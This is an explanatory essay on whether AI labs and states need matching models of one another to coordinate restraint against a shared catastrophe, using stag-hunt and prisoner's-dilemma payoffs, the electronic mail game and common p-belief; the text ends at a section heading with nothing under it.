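# Do actors need to predict each other to prevent a shared catastrophe?

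## The claim, and the kind of game in which it matters

Some dangers threaten many actors at once, whichever of them causes the harm. Examples include nuclear war, a climate pushed past a tipping point and, according to many researchers, an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes its makers' control. States and firms that face such a danger often find that holding back is worthwhile only if others do too, because a country that halts a risky programme while its rival continues gives up the gains and still faces most of the danger. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats this as an assurance problem, in which each actor would hold back if it could be sure enough that the others would too.

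A common view is that actors cannot act together until each has an explicit model of the danger and of what the others will do, and those models agree. If that is right, governments and firms should build shared forecasts and a shared theory of the danger before they expect any joint restraint. If it is wrong, they can put the effort into inspections, penalties or a plain public signal, and they may not have to settle their arguments about the danger first.

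The AI industry is a current example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described American developers who think a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow development.

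### Four premises

The claim contains four ideas. In them, restraint means holding back from the dangerous activity and racing means continuing it.

1. Each actor prefers restraint only if enough of the others show it too.
2. An actor will therefore hold back only when its confidence in the others' restraint is high enough.
3. That confidence needs an explicit model of the danger (what triggers it, how likely it is, how bad it would be) and of the others' future actions.
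4. These models must match from one actor to the next.

If actors prefer to cooperate only when others do, it takes little more than arithmetic to show that they need some confidence that others will. The claim that they need explicit, matching models of each other is much bigger. It concerns how organisations come to trust each other, and arithmetic can't establish it. Drivers, for example, trust oncoming traffic to keep to its side of the road without a model of any particular driver. The sections below test the premises against theory, laboratory experiments, the historical record and models of technology races.

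Several writers make a strong version of the claim. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the United States and China could carry out a cooperative policy on advanced AI only with robust mechanisms for sharing information. Those mechanisms would have to verify commitments and establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *The Missing Piece*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that integrating technical, governance and policy work requires a comprehensive "grand strategy" for AI, shared as a common goal. A related forum argument about uncontrollable AI sets a stronger condition, that the heads of the top laboratories must all believe that continuing the race would probably end in disaster,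 and each must know that the others believe it. Allan Krass made a similar claim about nuclear weapons in 1985, writing that verification rests on "a mutually shared recognition of the futility and danger of the arms race" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*).

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton 2021) gives the most worked-out argument for matching models. Clifton imagines two software agents in a game of Chicken, where each wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. Each agent sees its own slightly distorted copy of the payoffs. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone, and each agent picks the one with the highest total payoff in its own copy. A quarter of the time, each concludes that the other should yield, and they collide. Clifton infers that differences between private models can make bargaining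 fail, and that some known remedies seem to require a common, explicit model. In his own remedy, the agents report their models, average them and play the averaged game. To deter lying, an agent must refuse to continue when the two reports differ too much, so the procedure sometimes fails even when both agents use it well.

This mechanism is real, though simplified, and whether differing models do harm depends a good deal on the game. It works in Chicken because the two equilibria favour different sides, so a small error about the payoffs can change which side an agent thinks should yield. Where both sides prefer the same equilibrium, a small error doesn't change which one they favour.

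### What an actor can know about another

"What the others will do" runs together at least five kinds of fact. Suppose a laboratory called Alder wonders whether a rival, Birch, will train a dangerous new system next March. The following could all be true at the same time:

- Birch has the chips and the staff to do it. That is a capability.
- Birch would rather that neither laboratory trained such a system than that both did. That is a preference.
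- Birch's managers have decided to start on 1 March. That is an intention.
- They would cancel if Alder publicly cancelled first. That is a conditional plan.
- Birch will, with 90% probability, be training the system by April. That is a forecast of an act.

If Alder learns only the forecast, it races and the forecast comes true, but if it learns the conditional plan, both it and Birch cancel. The forecast was accurate but a worse guide for Alder than the plan, because it already included a guess about what Alder would do. Knowing only Birch's preference would not have helped much either, since Birch can sincerely prefer joint restraint and still intend to race because it doubts Alder. An analyst who looks only at capability would see that Birch is able to race, but that would still be true after Birch cancelled.

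The premise about explicit models needs more precise wording before anyone can test it. An actor that can move first and in public wants to know how the other would respond, but if both must move at the same time without seeing each other's choice, it has to rely on how likely the other is to act.

Firms have published conditional plans of this sort. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) quotes OpenAI's 2018 pledge that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". AGI means roughly a system that can stand in for human thought across most tasks. A rival that reads the pledge learns what OpenAI plans to do, but cannot tell whether OpenAI would count it as value-aligned. Conditional plans can also spread racing from one developer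 to another. According to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic has noted that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

Mengesha wants actors to disclose the reasoning that turns a warning sign into a decision, as well as the triggers themselves. He proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file if-then plans for a set library of scenarios, specifying thresholds, actions and resources. Bonds could give firms a reason to follow their plans, since a firm would forfeit its bond if its declared trigger occurred and it did nothing. The proposal is untested. It requires plans to be explicit but not to match, although the two requirements usually appear together. Mengesha argues that actors who cannot agree on the underlying probabilities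 can still disclose what they would do in response to new evidence of harm.

Explicit plans can also fail to end the race. If Alder's plan is "we stop if you stop" and Birch's is the same, both laboratories can follow their plans exactly and still race forever. To avoid this, one laboratory has to stop first, or both have to agree on a date to stop.

### Two games that look alike

Rousseau told the story that gave the stag hunt its name. In the version that *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) quotes, a party of hunters can take a deer only if every man stays at his post, but a hare runs past one of them, and he goes after it "without scruple". Game theorists turned the story into a table of payoffs for two players. The table here gives one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same. The units are arbitrary, but the order of the numbers and the gaps between them matter.

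| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both players do best when both hold back, but a player who holds back while the other races gets the worst result. The game has two equilibria in which both players make the same choice. In one, both hold back, and neither gains by racing alone (3 is less than 4). In the other, both race, and neither gains by holding back alone (0 is less than 2). A player's best move therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

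If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A player now gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back if the other holds back, and 2 by racing and 0 by holding back if the other races. Both players therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. Understanding each other better doesn't change this, because a player with a perfect forecast of its rival makes the same choice as a player with none.

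According to *Escaping the State of Nature*, players in a stag hunt defect because they fear their partner won't cooperate, while players in a prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. Reassurance can address the fear, but addressing the greed requires changing the payoffs, through a penalty, a subsidy or the prospect of dealing with the same partner again. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* observes that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, which makes the stag hunt the easier problem. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because a player who expects retaliation later gains less from defecting now.

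Katzke and Futerman distinguish two kinds of remedy in a similar way. They define a commitment device as something that changes a player's payoffs so that cooperating is its best move whatever the other player does. Verification changes only what each side believes about the other's conduct, not the payoffs. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh stakes as large as survival, so they put their hopes in verification. That makes sense only in a stag hunt, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a player who learns that its rival is holding back still does best by racing, for a payoff of 5.

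### How sure is sure enough

The stag hunt yields an exact figure for the confidence an actor needs. Let $p$ be the probability that an actor assigns to the other's restraint. Write $a$ for the payoff of joint restraint, $s$ for restraint alone, $t$ for racing alone and $r$ for joint racing. On average, restraint pays $pa + (1-p)s$ and racing pays $pt + (1-p)r$. Restraint does at least as well as racing when

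$$p(a-t) \;\geq\; (1-p)(r-s).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the required confidence:

$$p^* = \frac{r-s}{(r-s)+(a-t)}.$$

The formula depends on two regrets. The first, $r-s$, is what an actor loses by holding back when the other races. The second, $a-t$, is what it loses by racing when the other would have held back. In the running example these are 2 and 1, so $p^* = 2/(2+1) = 2/3$. An actor that thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it would much prefer that both held back.

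An actor with no idea what the other will do might treat the two actions as equally likely. Restraint then yields 2 on average and racing yields 2.5. Game theorists call racing risk-dominant here because, in a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher average payoff when the other player is equally likely to take either action. Equivalently, $p^*$ for restraint is above one half. Racing is therefore the safer individual choice in the running example, even though mutual restraint is the best joint outcome. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance, at first held that rational players of a stag hunt would settle on the outcome with the highest payoff for everyone. Harsanyi later changed his mind and took risk dominance as the criterion.

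His change of mind bears on an argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could establish trust in an agreement on superintelligent AI just by showing that they are reliably rational, since a rational state would have no reason to defect. But if two perfectly rational states each see only a 50% chance that the other will hold back, both will race, and each will have been right to do so. Rationality alone does not determine which of the two equilibria they reach. Katzke and Futerman argue more convincingly that verification could supply the initial trust, which would then grow as each side watched the other comply.

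They also argue that the critical probability is always below certainty and that it falls as the gap between the cooperative and competitive equilibria widens. The first claim is correct for any stag hunt. The second holds if the other payoffs stay fixed, but they may not. If joint restraint still yields 4 and joint racing 2, but racing alone yields 3.9 instead of 3, the gap between the equilibria is unchanged but $p^*$ rises from 0.67 to about 0.95. So even when everyone sees the catastrophe as terrible, an actor can still need to be nearly certain of the other's restraint if it expects racing alone to leave it almost as well off as joint restraint would.

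Published payoffs don't settle how much confidence real actors need, because they are illustrations, not measurements, and the confidence they imply ranges from 11% to 90%. *The Manhattan Trap* prints a table with 10 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing. If the lone racer gets 2 and the lone cooperator 0, as the argument requires (the printed table then lists the column player's payoff first), the required confidence is one in nine. The same paper also describes a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China builds one if the United States doesn't, which would be just as bad. The United States therefore builds, and would need 90% confidence that China would not build one in order to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the four outcomes exactly as the running example does, with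 5 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone. Any value for joint racing that fits this ranking gives a $p^*$ below three fifths.

### Which game an AI race is

Prediction matters in one game and not in the other, so it is important to know which one the actors are in, and writers on AI disagree. An Axios headline used the term "prisoner's dilemma." *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, although a laboratory may well face the two as one decision. By contrast, an essay in *Time* argues that somebody can win a classic arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the advanced AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move.

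The RAND model shows how both camps could be right. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability $x$, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ on average from its better odds of arriving first, but loses $c$. If the gain is larger than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs ordered as in a stag hunt.

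Put their payoffs into the formula for required confidence and nearly everything cancels:

$$p^* = \frac{(0.5-x)(A-B)}{c}.$$

The required confidence is the racer's edge divided by the shared loss. Take $A=10$, $B=2$ and $x=0.25$, so that the edge is 2. If the loss is 8, an actor needs to be only 25% sure that the other will hold back. If the loss is 3, it needs to be two-thirds sure, and as the loss falls towards 2, the required confidence approaches 100%. Below 2, no level of confidence is enough, and in this model the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

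*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, derives a similar boundary in a different way. It assumes that a builder either aligns its AI and wins, or fails and brings doom on everyone. The game then becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds $W/(W+|D|)$, where $W$ is the value of winning and $|D|$ the badness of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 10%, and the essay concludes that an agreement not to build is then feasible in the game-theoretic sense. This is true, but a feasible agreement can still require a lot of trust. Suppose, as a simplification, that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good. Each side then needs to be about 81% sure that the other won't build when the chance of doom is 12%, and 44% sure when it is 20%. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

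Neither model can be used to test the premise that the actors' models must match. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks and benefits. Without that assumption, their formula suggests that the actors' models don't have to match. How each government's estimate of the shared cost compares with the edge matters more than whether the estimates agree. With an edge of 2, a government that puts the cost at 3 and one that puts it at 8 will each hold back if it is two-thirds sure that the other will too. A government that puts the cost at 1 will race whatever it expects the other to do.

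### More actors, and beliefs about beliefs

Most shared dangers involve more than two parties. Suppose an actor faces five others, and restraint gives it a payoff of 4 only if all five hold back. If even one races, the payoffs fall to those in the right-hand column of the table. The actor still needs to be two thirds sure, but now that all five will hold back. If the five act independently and are equally likely to hold back, the actor must be about 92% sure of each one (the fifth root of 2/3). If it is only two thirds sure of each, the chance that all five hold back is 13%.

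Hume thought that two neighbours might manage to drain a meadow together, but that it was "difficult, and indeed impossible, that a thousand persons should agree in any such action". The formula supports his view, since each of the thousand would have to trust every other at about 0.9996. By contrast, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes restraint on AI so hard to coordinate, and notes that four of the people who seem caught up in the race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. If the decision lay with four people, each would need to trust the other three at about 0.87, which is still a high level of trust for competitors.

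Two assumptions raise these figures. The first is that everybody must hold back. If four of the five others were enough, the trust needed in each would drop from 0.92 to about 0.77. The second is that the actors choose independently. Actors who answer to the same treaty, or who have just seen the same accident, tend to hold back together or not at all. In the extreme case where all five always make the same choice, the trust needed in each falls back to two thirds.

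Actors cannot directly observe each other's type, which is game theorists' term for an actor's private characteristics, such as its preferences. The most important type is the hostile type, which races whatever the others do. If each of five actors independently has a 10% chance of being hostile, the chance that none of them is hostile is 59%. An actor that needs at least a two-thirds chance that the others won't race will therefore race itself, even if it is certain that every non-hostile actor would hold back.

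Even an actor that is not hostile may fail to hold back, because it is making the same calculation about the other. Birch holds back only if it is at least two thirds sure that Alder will. To predict what Birch will do, Alder therefore has to estimate Birch's estimate of Alder, which depends in turn on what Birch thinks Alder believes about Birch. These beliefs about what another actor believes are called higher-order beliefs. Alder can judge the danger correctly, know Birch's payoffs exactly and be right that Birch is not hostile, and still expect the wrong move because it has misjudged how much Birch trusts it.

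## How much each side must know about what the others know

Beliefs about beliefs form a chain with no obvious end. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and deterrence, described this problem for a couple who lose each other in a department store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through the example for a store with four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. She will go only if she is confident enough that he will, so he must also be confident that she is confident he will go, then that she is confident that he is confident she will go, and so on. Couples do find each other in shops, so either people need fewer of these levels than the argument suggests, or they have some way of reaching all of them at once.

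### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it, even if none of them knows that the others do. In the encyclopedia's example, each student in a class has heard that the teacher will be late, but each may think that nobody else has. If one student then says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

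In symbols, let $KE$ stand for "everyone knows $E$". Then $E$ is mutual knowledge when $KE$ is true, and common knowledge when every statement in this endless list is true:

$$KE,\quad KKE,\quad KKKE,\quad \ldots$$

To know something, in most of the results below, is to give it probability 1.

Even when everyone knows a fact, whether they know that the others know it can change what they do. Suppose two diners have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not her own, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. Neither moves at the first ring. Both wipe their faces at the second, because each reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and would have wiped hers at the first ring. Neither could have worked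 this out without the announcement, even though it told them only what they both already knew.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that two players can confirm a fact to each other any number of times and still be unable to act on it. In his game, with the payoffs of the running example, a fair coin decides whether a new AI system is dangerous or harmless, and only Alder finds out which. If the system is dangerous, the two laboratories are in the stag hunt, where each must be two thirds sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If the system is harmless, holding back yields 0 whatever the other does, while racing still yields 2 or 3.

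When the system is dangerous, Alder's computer automatically sends a message to Birch's, and each computer automatically answers any message it receives. Each message has the same small probability $\varepsilon$ of going missing, independently of the others, so eventually one is lost and the exchange stops. Each laboratory then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and chooses what to do. If one message in ten goes missing, an exchange runs to ten messages on average. By then both laboratories know about the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on for several more levels.

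Every exchange ends in silence, which each laboratory has to interpret. Suppose Alder has sent a message and heard nothing back. Either its message went missing, with probability $\varepsilon$, or the message arrived and Birch's answer went missing, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The second explanation is less likely because it requires one more message to get through first. Given the silence, the probability that Alder's own message went missing is

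$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}>\frac12 .$$

The same sum applies to any later message from either side. The table shows what follows when one message in ten goes missing.

| Laboratory and messages sent | What may have happened | Highest possible chance that the other holds back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, none | The system is harmless | Irrelevant | Race |
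| Birch, none | The system is harmless (10/11), or Alder's first message went missing (1/11) | 9% | Race |
| Alder, one | Its message went missing (10/19), or Birch's answer did (9/19) | 47% | Race |
| Birch, one | Its answer went missing (10/19), or Alder's second message did (9/19) | 47% | Race |
| Alder, two | Its second message went missing (10/19), or Birch's second answer did (9/19) | 47% | Race |

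If Alder has sent no messages, it knows the system is harmless, and it races. If Birch has sent none, it thinks Alder has very likely sent none either, so it races too. If Alder has sent one message, it thinks there is a more than 50% chance that Birch received nothing and will race. Even if Alder were certain that Birch would hold back after receiving the message, it could be at most 47% confident that Birch will hold back. It needs to be two-thirds confident to hold back itself, so it races. Birch therefore also races if it has sent one answer, and the same reasoning continues down the table for any number of messages.

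Making the network more reliable doesn't help. Even if only one message in a million is lost, the sender of the last unanswered message must put the probability that it was lost at slightly more than half, and both laboratories race even after exchanging a million messages. If the danger were common knowledge from the start, joint restraint would be an equilibrium. According to the abstract of *Faulty Communication*, which examines variations on the game, Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

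The game descends from an older puzzle about two generals on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will suffer a catastrophe, and their only messenger may not get through. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) recounts how the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used this "coordinated attack" problem in 1990 to show that processors on an unreliable network can't be guaranteed to agree, and that exact coordination requires common knowledge. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a short proof for two hikers with the same problem. Suppose some number of delivered messages makes it safe to act, and the smallest such number is, say, seven. The hiker who sent the seventh can't tell whether it arrived. If only six arrived, it isn't safe to act, so she doesn't.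 Seven messages are therefore not enough, which contradicts the assumption.

The hikers and the generals insist on certainty. Rubinstein's players would act on two-thirds confidence, and they still can't get there by exchanging messages.

### Common p-belief

In the same year, Monderer and Samet (1989) offered a way out in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* by replacing knowledge with belief of at least a given strength. A fact is common $p$-belief if every statement in the endless list above is true when "knows" is replaced by "gives a probability of at least $p$ to". They also proved that nobody has to check the levels one by one. An event $F$ is $p$-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it probability at least $p$. An event $E$ is common $p$-belief exactly when some $p$-evident event $F$ has happened that makes everyone give $E$ probability at least $p$.

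A broadcast is an example of such an event. Suppose a regulator announces the danger publicly, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of missing the announcement, independently of the other. A laboratory that hears it knows that the system is dangerous and is 90% sure that the other heard it too. The event "both heard" is therefore 0.9-evident, and when it happens the danger is common 0.9-belief. Suppose also that each laboratory's rule is to hold back if it hears the broadcast and to race otherwise. A laboratory that hears it is then 90% sure that the other will hold back, which is above the required two thirds, so it does best to hold back too. This remains true as long as each laboratory's chance of missing the broadcast is no more than one third.

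Private messages with the same 10% failure rate never do as well as a single announcement to both sides, however many are exchanged. They yield at most common 0.47-belief in the danger, because any event that might serve as $F$ includes a boundary case in which a laboratory can't tell whether its last message arrived. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result by adding a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding outcome even when the game is at most mutual knowledge between them.

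The broadcast rule needs a probability of only $p^*$ because a laboratory that hears the broadcast is certain of the danger. If the broadcast left some doubt, $p$ would have to be somewhat higher, since restraint is worthwhile only if the danger is real and the other laboratory also holds back.

Private messages can also succeed if the actors need less confidence. At a 10% failure rate, a laboratory with a $p^*$ below 47% can reasonably hold back after sending a single message, provided the other holds back on receiving it. In the RAND model, $p^*$ fell to 25% when the shared loss from acceleration was large compared with the racer's advantage. Two countries in that position could both hold back even with a fairly unreliable hotline. Rubinstein's result therefore depends on racing being risk-dominant, as it is in the running example.

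Common p-belief makes joint restraint possible but doesn't ensure it. Two laboratories that both hear the broadcast may still both race because each expects the other to, and this is also an equilibrium. Monderer and Samet's theorem gives the conditions under which actors can trust a rule for holding back, but they still need to have such a rule.

Krafft and colleagues tested whether people reason this way, using data from earlier experiments in which participants tried to coordinate more often when they could infer common knowledge. In their model, a person's chance of trying to coordinate equals the highest common p-belief she perceives. The model fit the data better than three alternatives, including one in which people reason only a fixed number of steps ahead. However, the data come from one simple task, and a good fit doesn't establish that people make this calculation.

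### What players must know to be in equilibrium

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) showed that an equilibrium needs much less than the common knowledge most theorists had assumed it depends on. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium. This follows almost by definition, since each player is making its best reply to what the others actually do. Alder doesn't have to know that Birch knows what Alder will do.

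Usually a player can only assign probabilities to the others' actions. Aumann and Brandenburger call these probabilities the player's conjecture. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows both sets of payoffs, knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational. Suppose Alder thinks that Birch might race. Alder knows Birch's payoffs and conjecture and knows that Birch is rational, so racing must be a best reply to Birch's conjecture. The same reasoning applies to what Birch thinks Alder might do. Alder has to know that Birch gives Alder's restraint, say, a 70% chance, but it doesn't have to know whether Birch knows that it knows this.

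Adding a third laboratory, Cedar, makes the requirements stricter. Alder might think Cedar is 80% likely to hold back, while Birch thinks it is 30% likely. Those conjectures can't both be part of the same equilibrium, because an equilibrium gives Cedar a single strategy. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore add two conditions for three or more players. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, which means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. If Alder and Birch pooled all their information about Cedar and still disagreed, they would not have a common prior. Simply assuming that Alder and Birch agree about Cedar isn't enough either. Aumann and Brandenburger construct an example in which the players agree about one another and meet the conditions that work for two players, but their conjectures still don't form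 an equilibrium.

These theorems give less support than they may seem to for the claim that actors' models of each other must match. Their conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, and players can "blunder into" an equilibrium while knowing very little. An equilibrium can also be unsafe. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's illustrations, two players each know what the other will do, and they end up in the worse of two equilibria. Similarly, two laboratories that are each certain the other will race satisfy every condition for two players, and they race even though their models of each other match perfectly.

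### Lederman's objection

Fagin and colleagues' standard textbook on reasoning about knowledge calls common knowledge "a prerequisite for day-to-day activities of coordination and agreement". Lederman (2017) quotes and rejects this claim in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*. He imagines generals who exchange 17 messages, stay in their camps and then have to tell the Queen that 17 weren't enough. He argues that a theory that calls their conduct rational must contain a false assumption. In experiments on games closely related to the electronic mail game, people often try for the better outcome after only a few messages.

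Lederman picks out the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Each row of the table above relies on a little more of this knowledge. To race after sending nothing, Birch only has to be certain that Alder is rational. To race after sending one message, Alder has to be certain that Birch is rational and that Birch is certain Alder is. The argument reaches the hundredth message only if the laboratories have a very long chain of such certainties about each other. Lederman accepts the mathematical result that players who commonly know they are rational coordinate only if they commonly know that they will. But he denies that people have common knowledge of their rationality.

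He then shows how little irrationality it takes to break the chain, in the sense that nobody playing the game actually has to be irrational. His payoffs give the same $p^*$ of two thirds and he also assumes that one message in ten goes missing, so his numbers carry over to the running example. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 60% chance that Alder is over-trusting and will hold back after sending one message, although the odds don't justify it. A more careful Alder would hold back only after sending two. Birch has sent one answer and heard nothing more. The over-trusting Alder will hold back in any case, and the careful one will hold back if Birch's answer arrived, which has a probability of 9/19. Birch's confidence is therefore

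$$0.6+0.4\times\frac{9}{19}=\frac{15}{19}\approx 0.79 .$$

That is more than two thirds, so a perfectly rational Birch holds back. A careful Alder that sees a 60% chance of facing this Birch can make the same calculation and hold back after two messages. Lederman shows that the players can still coordinate when each is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on through any finite number of levels, as long as the certainty stops at some level.

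This shows that rational actors can coordinate without common knowledge, but it is less reassuring than it is conclusive. With these numbers, Birch could hold back after one answer only if it put at least a 37% probability on Alder being over-trusting, which is a high probability to put on a competitor making that mistake. Birch's doubt must also be that Alder is too trusting. If Birch instead suspected Alder of being irrationally keen to race, the same reasoning would make Birch less confident.

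Lederman also appeals to models in which people reason only a few steps ahead, which he describes as the most popular explanation of behaviour in these games. Krafft and colleagues' result counts against him, because their common p-belief model did better than a model of that kind. Lederman's dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues more broadly that common knowledge isn't the best explanation of social behaviour, since people behave as if they had it in situations where they can't. Evidence that people act as common p-belief predicts doesn't refute this, because they might be using a cruder method that leads to the same behaviour.

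*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) redefines common knowledge so that people can have it, whereas Lederman keeps the usual definition and concludes that people can do without it. Moses, a computer scientist, was also the first, with Halpern, to analyse the generals' problem in terms of common knowledge. On the usual definition, everyone has to come to know a fact at the same instant. Any uncertainty about timing prevents this, so even two people shaking hands on a deal never quite have common knowledge of it. The new definition ties each person's knowledge to an event instead of a moment. For example, when a sender sends a letter, she knows that the receiver will know, when he receives it, that she knew the fact when she sent it, and so on.

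On this definition, a note sent by carrier pigeon can be common knowledge even though the flight takes between seven and eight hours. Two generals can also attack together at sundown if each needs only an hour to prepare and one sends an emissary at noon who will take between one and two hours. But the pigeon and the emissary must be certain to arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses say their definition doesn't rescue the electronic mail game, where messages may never arrive. They answer the complaint that common knowledge never occurs in real life, which is partly about clocks. They don't explain why attacking can be sensible after 17 messages, each of which might have gone missing. Explaining that requires either Lederman's doubts about rationality or a lower standard than certainty.

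In practice, a delay in receiving information may matter less than doubt about whether it will arrive. Two governments that are sure to receive an inspection report, one a week after the other, can both rely on it if the deadline for acting is late enough.

### How people act on shallow knowledge

If people can't tell a few levels of knowledge from an infinite number, that mistake may matter more than the theory. Bolander and colleagues designed a game to detect this mistake, which they call the "curse of shared knowledge". In the game, two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to her office. Each player gets a tiny penalty if both go to the canteen, and twice that penalty if both go to their offices. If they go to different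 places, the penalty can be 921 times the smallest penalty.

A player who arrives at 8:50 knows that she is early enough, but her colleague may have come at 9:00, which is too late. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early enough, but her colleague may have come at 8:50 and not know this. A player who arrives at 8:30 also knows that her colleague knows both are early enough. Each arrival ten minutes earlier adds another level of knowledge, but no arrival time makes it common knowledge that both were early enough. The players can rule out a mismatch only if both go to the office every day.

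Almost nobody did this. In the main experiment, 680 participants on an online labour platform played up to ten rounds in pairs, each starting with a $10 bonus. Always choosing the office, and saying so with full confidence, would have left both players with $9.80. The average player kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left. Another 122 university students, who played up to 30 rounds for imaginary money, did only slightly better. Participants chose the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50, and these rates barely changed with experience. As soon as one player arrived at 8:50, nearly half the pairs ended up in different places.

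Participants were asked afterwards what time it would be safe to go to the canteen if they could have agreed on one beforehand. About three quarters chose a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that no such time exists. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Some of them may have meant "common knowledge" only in its everyday sense, as Bolander and colleagues acknowledge, so the choices they made with money at stake are better evidence than their use of the term.

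The curse hurt these players as pairs, but it is less clear that each player was being foolish. A mismatch penalizes the player in the office as much as the one in the canteen, so a player should go to the canteen if she is more than about 50% sure that her colleague will. Given how people actually played, someone who arrives at 8:40, and whose colleague is equally likely to have arrived at 8:30 or 8:50, will find that colleague in the canteen about 70% of the time. A single player who understood the logic and went to her office would have done worse. Both players had to change together to do better, and the game gave them no way to arrange it.

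The same habit can help in other games. Suppose the system in the electronic mail game is dangerous, one message in ten goes missing, and Alder and Birch each hold back once they have sent a message. Nine times in ten, both hold back. Otherwise, Alder's first message goes missing and Alder holds back alone. Alder averages 3.6 and Birch 3.9, whereas two laboratories that reason their way through the whole table get 2 each. But when Alder hears no answer, it would average about 2.5 by racing and 1.9 by holding back, so the arrangement lasts only while Alder follows the rule without calculating which choice is better for it.

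The two cases differ in how large the loss from a mismatch is compared with the gain from joint success. In the running example, holding back alone loses 2 and joint restraint gains 2. In the canteen game, a mismatch costs up to $9.21 and meeting over coffee gains one cent. A government that thinks it would lose a war by holding back alone is closer to the canteen game, and shallow confidence would be dangerous for it. A firm that would lose a few weeks' lead by holding back alone is closer to the running example.

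### Which beliefs have to match

Bolander and colleagues are right that only common knowledge makes coordination completely safe, but actors facing a shared danger don't need complete safety. Common p-belief is a more useful standard for them. It requires only that each party be sufficiently confident that the situation calls for restraint and that the other believes so too.

The fourth premise requires much more than that. Suppose Alder thinks an unrestrained race has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and worries mainly about lawsuits, while Birch puts the chance at 40% and worries about human survival. If each would hold back when two-thirds confident that the other will too, and both have probably seen the same public commitment to a date, they can stop together without ever comparing their reasons. Each needs to predict what the other will do, but usually doesn't need to know how the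 other understands the danger. Agreement matters more among three or more actors, because their forecasts of one another can conflict even when each pair gets on well.

Disagreement about the danger matters again when it affects what an actor wants. If Birch hears that Alder's estimate is 5%, it may conclude that Alder is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever anyone else does. A second broadcast won't help then, because Birch already believes that Alder heard the first one but doubts that Alder prefers restraint at all.

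## How a small fear of hostile intentions can spread

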